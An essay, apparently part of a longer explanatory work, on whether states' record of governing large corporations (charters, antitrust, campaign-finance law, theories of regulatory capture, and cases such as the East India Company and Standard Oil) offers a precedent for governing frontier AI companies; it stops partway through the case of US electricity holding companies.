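# Democratic control of large corporations as a precedent for governing AI

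## What it takes to govern a large company

Democratic control of large corporations means that elected governments, with their courts and agencies, can set rules for powerful companies and enforce them when the companies object. Democratic states have attempted this for more than two centuries, with mixed results. Their record is now relevant to artificial intelligence because private companies train most of the strongest AI models. Frontier AI companies are those that train the most capable models of their day. It is an open question whether a state that wanted to restrain these companies, or the systems they build, could do so.

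The question matters most for catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes deaths on a vast scale or leaves people permanently unable to direct their own future. Safety tests, limits on dangerous models and pauses in development all take money or time. If no state can require them, they last only as long as managers choose to keep them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the documents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed before it sold shares to the public, and concluded that the company would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. This is one commentator's reading of a legal document, but the incentive is a common one. A company that holds back alone loses customers to its rivals, and a rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage.

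### What a corporation is

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, a status called legal personality. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, and outlive its founders. Its shareholders have limited liability, so if the company fails they lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors cannot take their houses. Its charter, the founding document that a government grants or accepts, sets out its purposes and powers. Private agreement alone could not create all of these features. Two merchants can agree to split their profits, but only the law can stop a stranger injured by their business from suing them personally.

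The legal scholar Michelle Meagher calls the corporation a creature of the state. In *Corporate Law, Antitrust, and the History of Democratic Control*, she recounts that companies in England and later in the United States once needed a royal decree or an act of the legislature to get a charter. Governments granted very few charters before 1800, mostly for transport, water supply, banking and insurance, and they attached conditions. A charter might limit the company to one line of business, cap its capital and debts, and expire after twenty years. If the company abused its privileges or failed to build a promised bridge, the government could ask a court to revoke the charter.

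These controls loosened over the nineteenth century. In *Dartmouth College* (1819), the US Supreme Court treated a charter as a contract that a state could not rewrite alone, so legislatures began reserving the right to amend or revoke new charters. General incorporation laws then let anyone form a company for any lawful purpose. That reduced favouritism in granting charters, but in Meagher's account it also turned incorporation, in the public mind, from a privilege into a right. From the 1870s, New Jersey dropped its limits on a company's size, scope and ownership of other companies to attract registration fees and taxes. Delaware later replaced New Jersey as the preferred state of incorporation for large US companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter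 also names a public purpose.

Since a corporation's powers come from law, a legislature could in principle take them back. It may be reluctant to, because states have come to rely on what corporations produce, as Meagher points out. This reliance gives companies structural power, which is influence that comes from the state's dependence on their investment, jobs, taxes or services and requires no lobbying. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, give the example of Singapore, where technology made up 17.7% of the economy in 2024. They argue that this kind of dependence lets companies deter strict oversight just by threatening to leave. The figure illustrates the dependence but is not evidence that Singapore gave up any particular rule.

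### Capacity to govern

A state can thus have legal authority over a company without controlling it. Capacity to govern is a state's ability to learn what a company is doing, decide on a rule, enforce it, and keep it in force against resistance. A state that lacks any one of these abilities can fail to govern even if it has the other three.

Learning is hard for officials because the company knows its own products best. Singh and Reuel note that when OpenAI released GPT-4, it declined to disclose the model's size, its data or its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. A rule for all models above some level of training compute is of little use if officials cannot find out how much compute a model used.

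To decide on a rule, a state needs a legislature or agency willing to act. Much depends on salience, the amount of attention voters pay to an issue. When few voters are watching, the companies concerned may be the only ones following the details. This increases the danger of regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered, by law or in practice, toward the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's.

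Enforcement takes inspectors, courts and penalties larger than the profit from breaking the rule. It also takes time. Regulatory lag is the time between good evidence of a harm or a dominant position and an enforced rule, so it includes any delay between passing a law and enforcing it.

Even then a company can keep fighting. It can sue, fund the lawmakers' opponents, move, or turn to another level of government. In the United States, an industry that loses in the state legislatures can ask Congress to override state laws with federal law, which is called preemption. The old charter controls failed at this last stage. In 1892 Ohio won a court case that forced Standard Oil out of its trust, an arrangement that put many nominally separate companies under one board of trustees. Ohio had found out what the company was doing, made a decision and enforced it. But it could not stop New Jersey from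 offering easier charter terms, and the trusts, which had lobbied for those terms, could re-form as single giant corporations.

The tools a state can use on a company are older than AI, and most of them are general:

- Charter terms limit what a company may do or own, with loss of the charter as the final penalty.
- Antitrust is the law against monopolies and agreements that restrict competition, including the power to break companies up.
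- Licensing before sale keeps a product off the market until its maker has satisfied a regulator, as with new medicines.
- Liability lets people whom a company has harmed sue it for compensation.
- Tax takes a share of profits or makes a harmful activity more expensive.
- Public ownership puts all or part of a business under the government's direction.
- Criminal law punishes companies with fines and their managers with prison.

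Licensing applies before harm occurs and puts the burden of proof on the company, while liability and criminal penalties mostly apply afterwards. After a catastrophe they may be useless, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and limited liability shields its shareholders from paying the rest.

For AI companies, Singh and Reuel add some tools that work through the companies' inputs. A government can restrict the sale of advanced chips or refuse to supply electricity from a grid it controls. The second threat becomes stronger as data centres' demand for electricity grows, and that demand is expected to reach about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double its level when Singh and Reuel wrote. But they also list ways in which governments strengthen the same companies, including subsidies, favourable rules and protection from antitrust cases. They sort these actions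 into types and do not measure which prevail. Their framework does show that a government may have every tool on the list but not want to use them, because it sees its AI companies as assets against a rival country.

### The rules on political money

A company that wants to keep those tools from being used can lobby and spend on elections. Lobbying means paying people to influence lawmakers or officials directly. US federal law requires lobbyists to register and file reports, but it doesn't limit how much a company may pay them out of its ordinary revenue. The rules on election spending are more complicated.

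Federal limits on corporate campaign money begin with the Tillman Act of 1907. Congress banned corporate contributions to federal campaigns after investigations found that corporations had given huge sums to the Republican campaign that kept Theodore Roosevelt in office in 1904. Enforcement was weak. According to an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, companies went on supplying members of Congress with office space, typewriters and free travel, and kept campaign workers on their own payrolls. The ban still stands, but a company may set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects donations from its shareholders and managers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), a person may give such a committee at most $5,000 a year, and the committee may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election.

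In January 2010, the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* gave corporations a much broader way to spend money on elections. The Court struck down the ban on independent expenditures by corporations, meaning money spent urging voters to elect or defeat a candidate without coordinating with any candidate or party. According to a summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the Court reasoned that independent spending does "not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", and that a speaker's wealth is no ground for limiting political speech. The Court upheld disclosure rules and left the ban on direct corporate contributions in place.

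An appeals court soon concluded in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending cannot corrupt, the government has no reason to limit gifts to groups that only spend independently. These groups became known as super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They may take money from individuals, corporations, unions and other PACs, according to the FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)*. So a company that may not give money from its treasury to a candidate may give $50 million to a super PAC that advertises for that candidate. Federal contractors, including AI companies that sell to the government, may not give to super PACs, but their founders and investors may still give their own money.

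In June 2026 the Supreme Court went further by striking down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The FEC reported in *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) that Congress may target only quid pro quo corruption, meaning a contribution in exchange for an official act. The Court rejected "undue influence" as a ground for limits. This leaves a large gap in protecting the capacity to govern, since a lawmaker who votes more gently because an industry might fund an opponent has made no bargain.

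Canada's Supreme Court, by contrast, upheld limits on outside groups' election advertising by six votes to three, although it agreed that they restrict free expression, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Harper v Canada (2004)*. For a general election called in the year from April 2025, the cap on such advertising was C$617,400 per group, according to State and Federal Communications' *Expense Limits Updated for Third Party Political Activities in Canadian Federal Elections* (2025). Parliament tightened the rules again in June 2026, so that registered outside groups may in general pay for election activity only with contributions from Canadian individuals. The Government of Canada's amended *Canada Elections Act* (2026) makes an exception for groups that get no more than a tenth of their revenue from contributions, so an ordinary company, whose revenue comes from sales,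 can still spend its own money.

In 2025, however, the same court voted five to four to strike down Ontario's cap on third-party political advertising in the year before an election, because political parties faced no similar cap and could drown out other voices. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada strikes down Ontario's third party ad spending limits* reports that the majority still reaffirmed the country's egalitarian model of elections.

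### The size of a frontier AI company

Anthropic's share sale put one frontier company's accounts on public record. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes its figures from the company's amended filing of 2 November 2026. Revenue for the three months to the end of September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months. On 19 November the company completed the largest initial share sale in history, raising $81.3 billion. At the day's highest share price, its value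 briefly exceeded $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

At that rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in the equivalent of Canada's C$617,400 cap in under five minutes, so money is unlikely to limit such a company's political spending in a country without a cap. Its commitments may matter more than its revenue, because builders, chip makers, power companies and lenders all stand to lose if a new rule slows the company down. This gives it structural power even before it hires lobbyists. But governments can withhold the chips, building permits and grid connections it needs.

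### The precedent argument

A precedent argument is any inference from how well states have governed corporations to how well they will govern AI. The hopeful version runs:

1. Democratic states have brought very powerful corporations under control, against determined resistance.
2. AI companies are corporations, and they hold their powers from the same law.
3. So democratic states can probably govern AI.

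The pessimistic version starts from the same history:

1. Democratic states have often failed to control corporations, or have managed it only after long delay and great harm.
2. AI companies can resist at least as well as earlier corporations, and AI may allow less time for delay.
3. So democratic states will probably govern AI badly or too late.

The two opening premises are compatible, since a mixed record contains both successes and failures. The dispute is about how common each was, what distinguished them, and whether AI resembles the successes or the failures.

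In both conclusions, "AI" also refers to two different things. An AI company has a charter, managers, a bank account and an address where an official can deliver a court order, so the corporate record applies to it directly. An AI system is the trained model together with the software that lets it act. Applying the record to systems requires another premise. One possible premise is that companies control their systems, so a state that governs the company also governs the system. Another is that a corporation is a kind of artificial agent, stronger than any one person, and that what worked on corporations will work on AI systems. Either premise could hold for today's models and fail for advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the work that people do, including AI research. For example, a company might obey every government order and still be unable to control its own AI system.

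## Theories of why companies can outweigh the public in politics

Whether the record of governing corporations carries over to AI depends partly on why companies won or lost political disputes. It is odd that they win at all in a democracy, since managers and shareholders cast only a small share of the votes. Economists and political scientists have proposed several explanations since the 1960s. More than one can be true at once, but they imply different conditions under which a company would lose.

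### Few large winners, many small losers

Suppose a proposed rule would give five firms $100 million each and cost 100 million people $6 each. The firms would gain $500 million in total and the public would lose $600 million, so the rule would make the country poorer. The rule would fail if everyone understood it and voted on it.

Suppose either side can run a $10 million campaign that moves the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. A firm that pays for the whole campaign expects to gain $20 million from it, so it would pay even if the other four firms gave nothing. A counter-campaign would be worth even more to the public, saving it an expected $120 million for ten cents a person. But nobody has a selfish reason to give the ten cents. If influence rises in proportion to spending, ten cents changes the rule's chances by two in a billion, which is worth about a millionth of a cent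 to someone with $6 at stake. Anyone who keeps the ten cents also still benefits if the others pay.

The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, showed that this problem is general. Rational, self-interested members of a large group will not voluntarily pay for something that every member enjoys regardless of who paid. Members of a small group often will, because a group of five firms, for example, will notice which of them has not contributed and can bargain over it. Large groups need "selective incentives", Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. For example, a union may make membership a condition of employment, and a medical association may offer its members insurance and journals. Consumers rarely have anything similar. In a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson observed that there is no major country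 where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them.

Higher stakes do not remove the problem. If the rule threatened each person's life, and each valued that life at $10 million, ten cents would still buy only two cents' worth of protection. Concern for other people changes the result much more. Someone who counted all 100 million losses of $6 as their own would get $1.20 of benefit for ten cents. Olson thought such altruism usually had no practical importance in economic matters, though he also said his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups. Groups that campaign about catastrophic risk probably have more in common with philanthropic and religious groups than with trade associations.

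Olson concluded that single industries organise easily because they often have few members, but that business as a whole has the same difficulties as any other large group. Of 421 US trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The National Association of Manufacturers, which represented business more broadly, spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics in the mid-twentieth century and still failed to stop measures it opposed. An industry should therefore do best on a tariff or tax loophole that concerns only itself, and worse on questions that divide the country. The political scientist Mark Smith later found something similar for the US Chamber of Commerce, which, according to American Affairs, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

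### What industries want from the state

Olson explained which groups organise. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an organised industry would try to get regulation, which he thought was as a rule "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry might want subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or government help in fixing prices.

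Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but the cash would have attracted new refiners seeking a share. The quota kept the gains with existing firms. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

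Politicians make rules that favour an industry because parties need votes and resources, and the industry can offer both. A voter casts one vote for a representative who will decide hundreds of issues, and has little reason to study any one of them. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined opponents, while the voters who benefit from the refusals hardly notice.

Stigler's evidence supports a weaker claim than his famous sentence. In the early 1930s, US states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer, so that trucks competed less with trains, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.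 This is good evidence that organised interests shape rules, but farmers and the condition of the roads mattered as well as the railroads. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and lawyers, gave results he called "not robust". A retrospective essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea.

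In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman put the voters back in. In his model, a politician sets a regulated price *p* to get as much political support as possible. Support *M* rises with the industry's profit *π* and falls as the price rises. The politician raises the price until the support gained from a little more profit equals the support lost from a slightly higher price:

*M*<sub>π</sub> · *π′(p)* = −*M*<sub>p</sub>

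Here *M*<sub>π</sub> is the support gained per extra dollar of profit, *π′(p)* is the extra profit from a small price rise, and −*M*<sub>p</sub> is the support lost directly from that price rise. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so *π′(p)* is zero there. A small price cut from that point would cost the industry almost nothing and please voters, so the politician sets a price below the monopoly price. The industry therefore gets only part of what it wants, and it gets less when voters become more sensitive to the harm from higher prices.

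Peltzman has also stressed that a rule can help the public and the largest firms at once. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of drug regulation, in which large companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective more easily than small ones. A licence for frontier AI models might have the same effect. The benefit to large companies would not by itself show that the licence was bad for safety, or that they had arranged it.

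### What officials do not know

An official who wants only to serve the public can still write a bad rule for lack of information, which companies sometimes hide. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) describes how the chemical company DuPont hid information and relied on trade secret law to delay liability by more than 30 years for contaminating water near its West Virginia factory.

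Companies often don't need to hide anything, because officials who lack expertise appoint experts, and many of the people who understand an industry work in it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied a Dutch committee on company takeovers that managers dominated. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), which summarises his book, explains that the managers' highest priority was keeping their defences against hostile takeovers. Those defences survived, so the committee's work could look like a failure even though the managers got what they most wanted.

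The information gap is likely to be widest for a new technology that only its makers can test. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) combines this point with the theories of Olson and Stigler to argue against special laws for AI. It argues that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they need and that the best-organised companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rely mostly on courts applying general law, such as fraud law and liability for harm.

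The diagnosis is plausible but does not show which remedy is best. Judges also know less than the company does, and they mostly act after the damage is done. Companies that can shape a new AI statute can also lobby for exemptions from general liability. The knowledge gap is also partly a result of policy, since a government can hire its own engineers, require disclosure, conduct inspections, and ask a company's rivals what they know.

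### Dependence on investment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977), where he called it the privileged position of business. As The New York Review of Books summarised his argument in 1978, governments need production to continue and grow but have little power over the owners of capital, so they have to persuade them to invest by offering subsidies, tariffs, tax rebates and publicly funded research.

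Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison" added that markets punish reforms automatically. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates this with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Some firms hire fewer people and others move abroad, each only to protect its own profits. Ministers who expect unemployment to rise will drop the proposal before anyone lobbies against it. Olson's problem does not arise, because investors can stop investing without organising.

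The main objection is that business often loses. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, writes that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile those losses with the state's supposed dependence on capital. The theory is also hard to test. If a minister abandons a rule for fear of losing a factory, there may be no record of it, just as there would be none if the minister had never wanted the rule, so a theory that counts both cases as proof of business power cannot be disproved.

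More recent work treats the dependence between governments and companies as mutual and examines which companies a government needs, which makes the idea easier to test. Hungary built its economy around German carmakers, among other foreign investors. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) cites research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan showing that after the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept its bargains with manufacturers. In Ireland, governments of different parties kept tax policies that suited Silicon Valley companies, and those companies came to depend on Ireland to defend their interests in the European Union.

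On this view, a company is powerful when the government has no good substitute for it and it can credibly threaten to go elsewhere. An AI company planning a data centre can make countries compete to host it. Once the company has spent billions on the building and its power supply, its threat to leave is weaker, at least for that site.

### Money and power in a loop

Zingales argues that market power and political power can reinforce each other. He calls the result the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. A company with little competition makes large profits and uses some of its resources to influence the rules. Favourable rules then keep out competitors, which protects the profits that pay for more influence.

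Dominance increases both a company's ability to influence politics and its need to do so. A company that will clearly still exist in ten years can make an official a credible, unspoken promise of a future job. Zingales notes that during the 2008 financial crisis, an offer from Citigroup meant little while people doubted that the bank would survive, but JP Morgan Chase could still make believable offers. A dominant company also has more to lose from politics, because a legislature could take away the large profits that come from its market position.

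The East India Company shows how long a company can use the profits from a political privilege to keep that privilege. In 1600, England granted it a 15-year trading monopoly. The company used loans to the Treasury, lobbying and bribes to keep at least part of that monopoly until 1833.

Big companies spend very little on lobbying compared with their size, which seems to count against the theory. Google spent $16 million in 2014, about 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales offers two replies. Companies may need little money because the public is so badly organised, as Olson would expect. Or officials may know what a powerful company wants and give it without payment, much as a feared Mafia boss rarely has to pay bribes. He therefore recommends judging corporate power by what companies get rather than what they spend. That is reasonable, but it means low spending no longer counts against the theory,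 so someone has to show that the company caused the favourable outcome.

The loop also does not always hold. Zingales's own examples include the video rental chain Blockbuster, whose network of shops strongly deterred competitors until people could rent films over the internet. He also credits US campaign finance law, antitrust and the New Deal with reducing corporate power between 1907 and the 1940s. New technology or a determined government can break the loop, but the theory gives no way to predict when either will appear.

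### When voters pay attention

Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, offers a theory of when companies prevail, arguing that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." When few voters care about an issue, politicians gain nothing by mastering its details or fighting the managers who already know them. Managers then get their way in committees and private meetings, through what Culpepper calls quiet politics. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argues that their advantages are lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, not campaign donations. If he is right, limits on political money would leave much of their power in place.

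When an issue becomes prominent, a politician can win votes by opposing the companies, and the managers' expertise counts for less. This depends on the media, because voters can punish a government only for things they hear about. In 2021 Culpepper added the worry that audiences no longer share the same news. Politicians have less to fear from a scandal if half the country never hears of it.

Business can still win when an issue gets public attention. Swiss voters approved limits on executive pay over the united opposition of business, but they rejected an inheritance tax after business associations said it would kill small and medium-sized firms.

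Public attention also fades before a law's detailed rules are settled. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to write a rule letting large investors nominate candidates for company boards. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued. Zingales recounts that it won because the SEC had not done an adequate cost-benefit analysis. He later offered to do the analysis for free, but the SEC had moved on to other business. Public anger had pushed the law through Congress, but few people followed the court case. Similarly, an AI law passed after a frightening accident could weaken in the years when agencies write the detailed rules and companies challenge them.

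In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and hold the state to account. If the state is too weak, nobody can enforce rules or protect people from one another, and if society is too weak, the state becomes despotic. In the narrow corridor between these extremes, state and society each grow stronger in response to the other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. For instance, when a state gains the capacity to tax and regulate, citizens respond with unions, newspapers and wider voting rights that keep that capacity under control.

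The book is not mainly about companies, but its argument applies to them. A stronger regulator is not enough if the public cannot stop the industry or the government from misusing it, and an angry public can do little through an agency with no inspectors. Zingales describes a similar balance between states and firms. Companies take control of a state that is too weak, while a state that is too strong seizes their property. He thinks the United States in the later twentieth century and the Scandinavian countries today have come closest to this balance.

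The weakness of both accounts is that the balance is hard to measure separately from its results. If we judge that a country is in the corridor because it governs well, being in the corridor cannot explain why it governs well. A separate question is whether advanced AI would upset the balance by reducing the state's need for citizens' work and taxes, on which their power has partly rested.

### Proving capture

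These theories make it easy to see capture everywhere. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), warn that people often allege it on thin evidence, sometimes just because a rule pleased an industry. They propose a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. set out what the public interest required, in terms that others can challenge with evidence;
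2. show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry sought this shift and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it.

An antitrust case that Zingales discusses shows how hard the test is to meet. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, but the commissioners voted unanimously to drop the case. Zingales notes that people from Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times from President Obama's inauguration in January 2009 to October 2015. The staff report gives some support for the first two steps, although the commissioners could have disagreed with it in good faith. The visits are weak evidence for the third step because the FTC is not part of the White House and the count includes nearly three years of visits after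 the FTC closed the case in January 2013.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still helps but less than it should. Stigler's followers often treated capture as a reason to deregulate, but weak capture is a reason to reform the agency.

Even a proven case of capture would not show how common capture is, and theory alone cannot show how large any of these effects are. In the example of the five firms, I assumed that $10 million changed the rule's chances by 20 percentage points.

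One firm would pay for the campaign alone only if it raised the chances of success by more than 10 percentage points, and all five together would pay only if it raised them by more than 2. The small sums that companies spend on lobbying could therefore mean that influence is cheap or that lobbying buys little of it. Finding out which is true requires measuring how much lobbying changes outcomes.

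## Cases in which states brought large companies under control

States have sometimes brought companies under control even when the companies were richer and better informed than the officials who dealt with them. Five examples are the English East India Company, Standard Oil, the US electricity holding companies, the US drug industry and the telephone company AT&T. All five eventually came under some form of control, so they can't show how often states succeed. But most of these companies defeated or escaped at least one earlier attempt, and comparing the attempts gives some idea of why some succeeded and others failed.

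### The East India Company

By the 1760s the East India Company was a government as well as a trading monopoly. Its commander Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and by 1765 the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) reports that the company's army grew from 18,000 men in 1763 to 154,500 in 1805. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century, more than many nations had.

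The company also had strong support in Parliament. In *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, Bogart (2016) reports that 57 members of the House of Commons represented its interests in 1784 and 101, about 15% of the House, in 1805. According to Open's *The First Predator*, MPs voted for a legal distinction that kept the company's territory out of the Crown's hands, and nearly a quarter of those who voted for it owned company stock.

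Ministers needed the East India Company's money because the Seven Years' War had doubled the national debt to £140 million. Clive had written to William Pitt that the company could make £2 million a year from its Indian conquests, and Pitt thought it better to tax those profits than the American colonists (*The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2019). The government soon obtained £400,000 a year from the company. Customs duties on its trade brought in more, about 7.5% of all government revenue in 1770.

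This arrangement broke down in 1772. War in India had drained the company's cash, its shares fell, and the directors asked the government for a loan and tax relief. By then Parliament was hearing reports of corruption and a devastating famine in Bengal under company rule. Many MPs, once tied to the company by their investments, had also lost money on its shares and were now angry with it.

Lord North's government lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and used the loan as leverage, capping dividends at 6% until the company repaid it. The Regulating Act of the same year created a governor-general with a council on which Parliament's nominees had a majority, set up a supreme court in Bengal, and banned officials from accepting presents. It also let ministers read the company's letters from India, so the state could learn what was happening there, although the letters took months to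 arrive.

Some of the provisions backfired. North thought that richer shareholders would behave better, so the Act doubled the stock a shareholder needed to vote. This disenfranchised 1,246 of 2,153 shareholders, and Robins argues that it made it easier for a few men who had grown rich in India to take over the company. Parliament also let the company ship tea directly to America on favourable terms to help it sell 18 million pounds of surplus tea, and the colonists responded with the Boston Tea Party.

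The company could still defeat a government. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a bill to place it under much tighter control. Its directors and shareholders joined with the king to defeat the bill in the House of Lords, and helped bring down Fox's coalition. The next year William Pitt the Younger passed a milder law that created a Board of Control. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains that the board's six government appointees would monitor and direct the company's policies.

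Pitt's India Act of 1784 declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's wishes. The East India Company controlled about 7% of the subcontinent that year and 62% in 1856. War with France gave ambitious governors a justification for expansion, and Parliament did not punish the ones who succeeded. The British government supervised the company through a board, but the government often wanted the territory too.

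In 1813 Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India. Merchants in Liverpool and manufacturers in Manchester had tried to open the trade in the early 1790s and won only a small concession, but in 1813 they returned with 130 petitions and a better organised campaign. Bogart points to two other changes. An assassin had killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812, and after the election that followed, the proportion of the company's MPs who sided with the government fell from 57% to 28%. The government also needed the Indian trade less. The company's goods other than tea came mainly from India, and customs on them had fallen from 4% of government revenue in 1790 to 0.2% in 1810. Customs on tea from China still supplied 4.5%, and Parliament left the China monopoly in place for another twenty years.

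That monopoly ended in 1833, after another wave of petitions and an electoral reform that had halved the company's representation in the Commons. Its shareholders voted 477 to 52 to give up trading in return for a dividend of 10.5% a year, which Parliament guaranteed and charged to Indian taxpayers. A City accountant had found that the company owed nearly £25 million more than it could cover.

The company continued to govern India as the state's agent until Indian soldiers and civilians rose against it in 1857. The Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, and the company was dissolved in 1874, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. Parliament took 60 years from the Regulating Act to end the company's trade and 85 to end its rule.

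Britain had brought the company under control, but Indians had no vote in how it did so. The manufacturers who broke the monopoly also benefited from tariffs that reached 78% on Indian calico, a cotton cloth. Dhaka's textile exports to Britain stopped within four years, and its population fell from 150,000 to 20,000 by 1840. Mechanised mills would have hurt Indian weavers anyway, but the tariffs closed the British market to them while British cloth entered India almost freely.

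### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, founded in Ohio in 1870, refined about 90% of American oil by 1880. It shipped so much that railroads gave it secret discounts, which let it undersell other refiners and then buy them. In January 1882 its investors placed their shares in a trust run by nine trustees. Ohio won a lawsuit against the company in 1892, but no single state could keep the business broken up while another state offered it a charter. By 1899 a New Jersey holding company, a company that exists to own shares in others, controlled the whole group.

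In 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act, which outlawed monopolisation and agreements that restrained trade between states. For more than a decade it did little to stop large mergers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1895 that manufacturing was not interstate commerce, and prosecutors used the law against striking workers. Meagher adds that Congress based the Act on older court doctrine that tolerated "reasonable" monopoly power, and that it chose not to require federal charters, which would have been a stronger measure.

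The journalist Ida Tarbell, whose father had been an independent oil producer, published a detailed history of Standard Oil in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 to 1904. Independent producers and refiners had complained for decades about the company's railroad discounts, and Tarbell gave their complaints a national audience. In 1906 the federal Bureau of Corporations, which could investigate large businesses, reported that the company was still receiving secret railroad rates. Theodore Roosevelt's government sued the company that November, although Standard Oil executives had given his 1904 campaign about $100,000.

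The government won its case against Standard Oil at trial in 1909 and in the Supreme Court in May 1911, less than five years after it sued but 21 years after the Sherman Act. The Court gave the company six months to split into more than thirty businesses. It also said that the Act banned only unreasonable restraints of trade, which gave future monopolists a defence. Standard Oil's own lawyer, Samuel Dodd, had advocated this reading.

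Standard Oil's owners profited from its breakup. Each shareholder received a proportional stake in every successor company, and Rockefeller had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil. Investors could now see the accounts of businesses that Standard Oil had kept private, and the spread of the car was increasing demand for petrol. Many of the new shares roughly doubled in price within a year. By common estimates, Rockefeller's fortune rose from about $300 million in 1911 to about $900 million in 1913.

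The companies created by Standard Oil's breakup had the same owners, so at first they competed little and mostly kept to their old territories. Competition had also begun to grow before the judgment, as new firms such as Gulf and Texaco emerged after the Texas oil discoveries of 1901 and helped reduce Standard Oil's share of refining to roughly two-thirds. The breakup therefore probably sped up a decline already under way. Its clearer achievement was to show that the federal government could dismantle the country's most powerful company and have the order obeyed.

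### The electricity holding companies

In the 1920s a few financial groups took control of most of the US electricity industry by stacking holding companies on top of one another. Suppose a local power company has raised $100 million, half from bonds and half from voting shares. Controlling it takes about half of the shares, or $25 million. A holding company can buy those shares with money raised the same way, half from bonds and half from voting shares, so controlling the holding company costs only $6.25 million. Adding another holding company reduces the cost of controlling the power company to about $1.6 million.

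Bondholders at every layer expected their interest, so a small fall in the power company's profits could ruin the companies above it. Those at the top could also charge the local companies inflated fees for engineering and management, which customers then paid through their bills. State commissions set electricity prices but had little authority over a holding company in another state. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned industry.

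Samuel Insull's Chicago-based utility group, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932 and wiped out the savings of hundreds of thousands of small investors. By then the FTC had been investigating the industry for four years. The industry had lobbied in 1928 for the FTC to run the inquiry because it expected a Senate investigation to be harsher. But the FTC investigated thoroughly, documenting the industry's inflated fees and finding that it had paid professors and pressed schools to drop textbooks that favoured public ownership.

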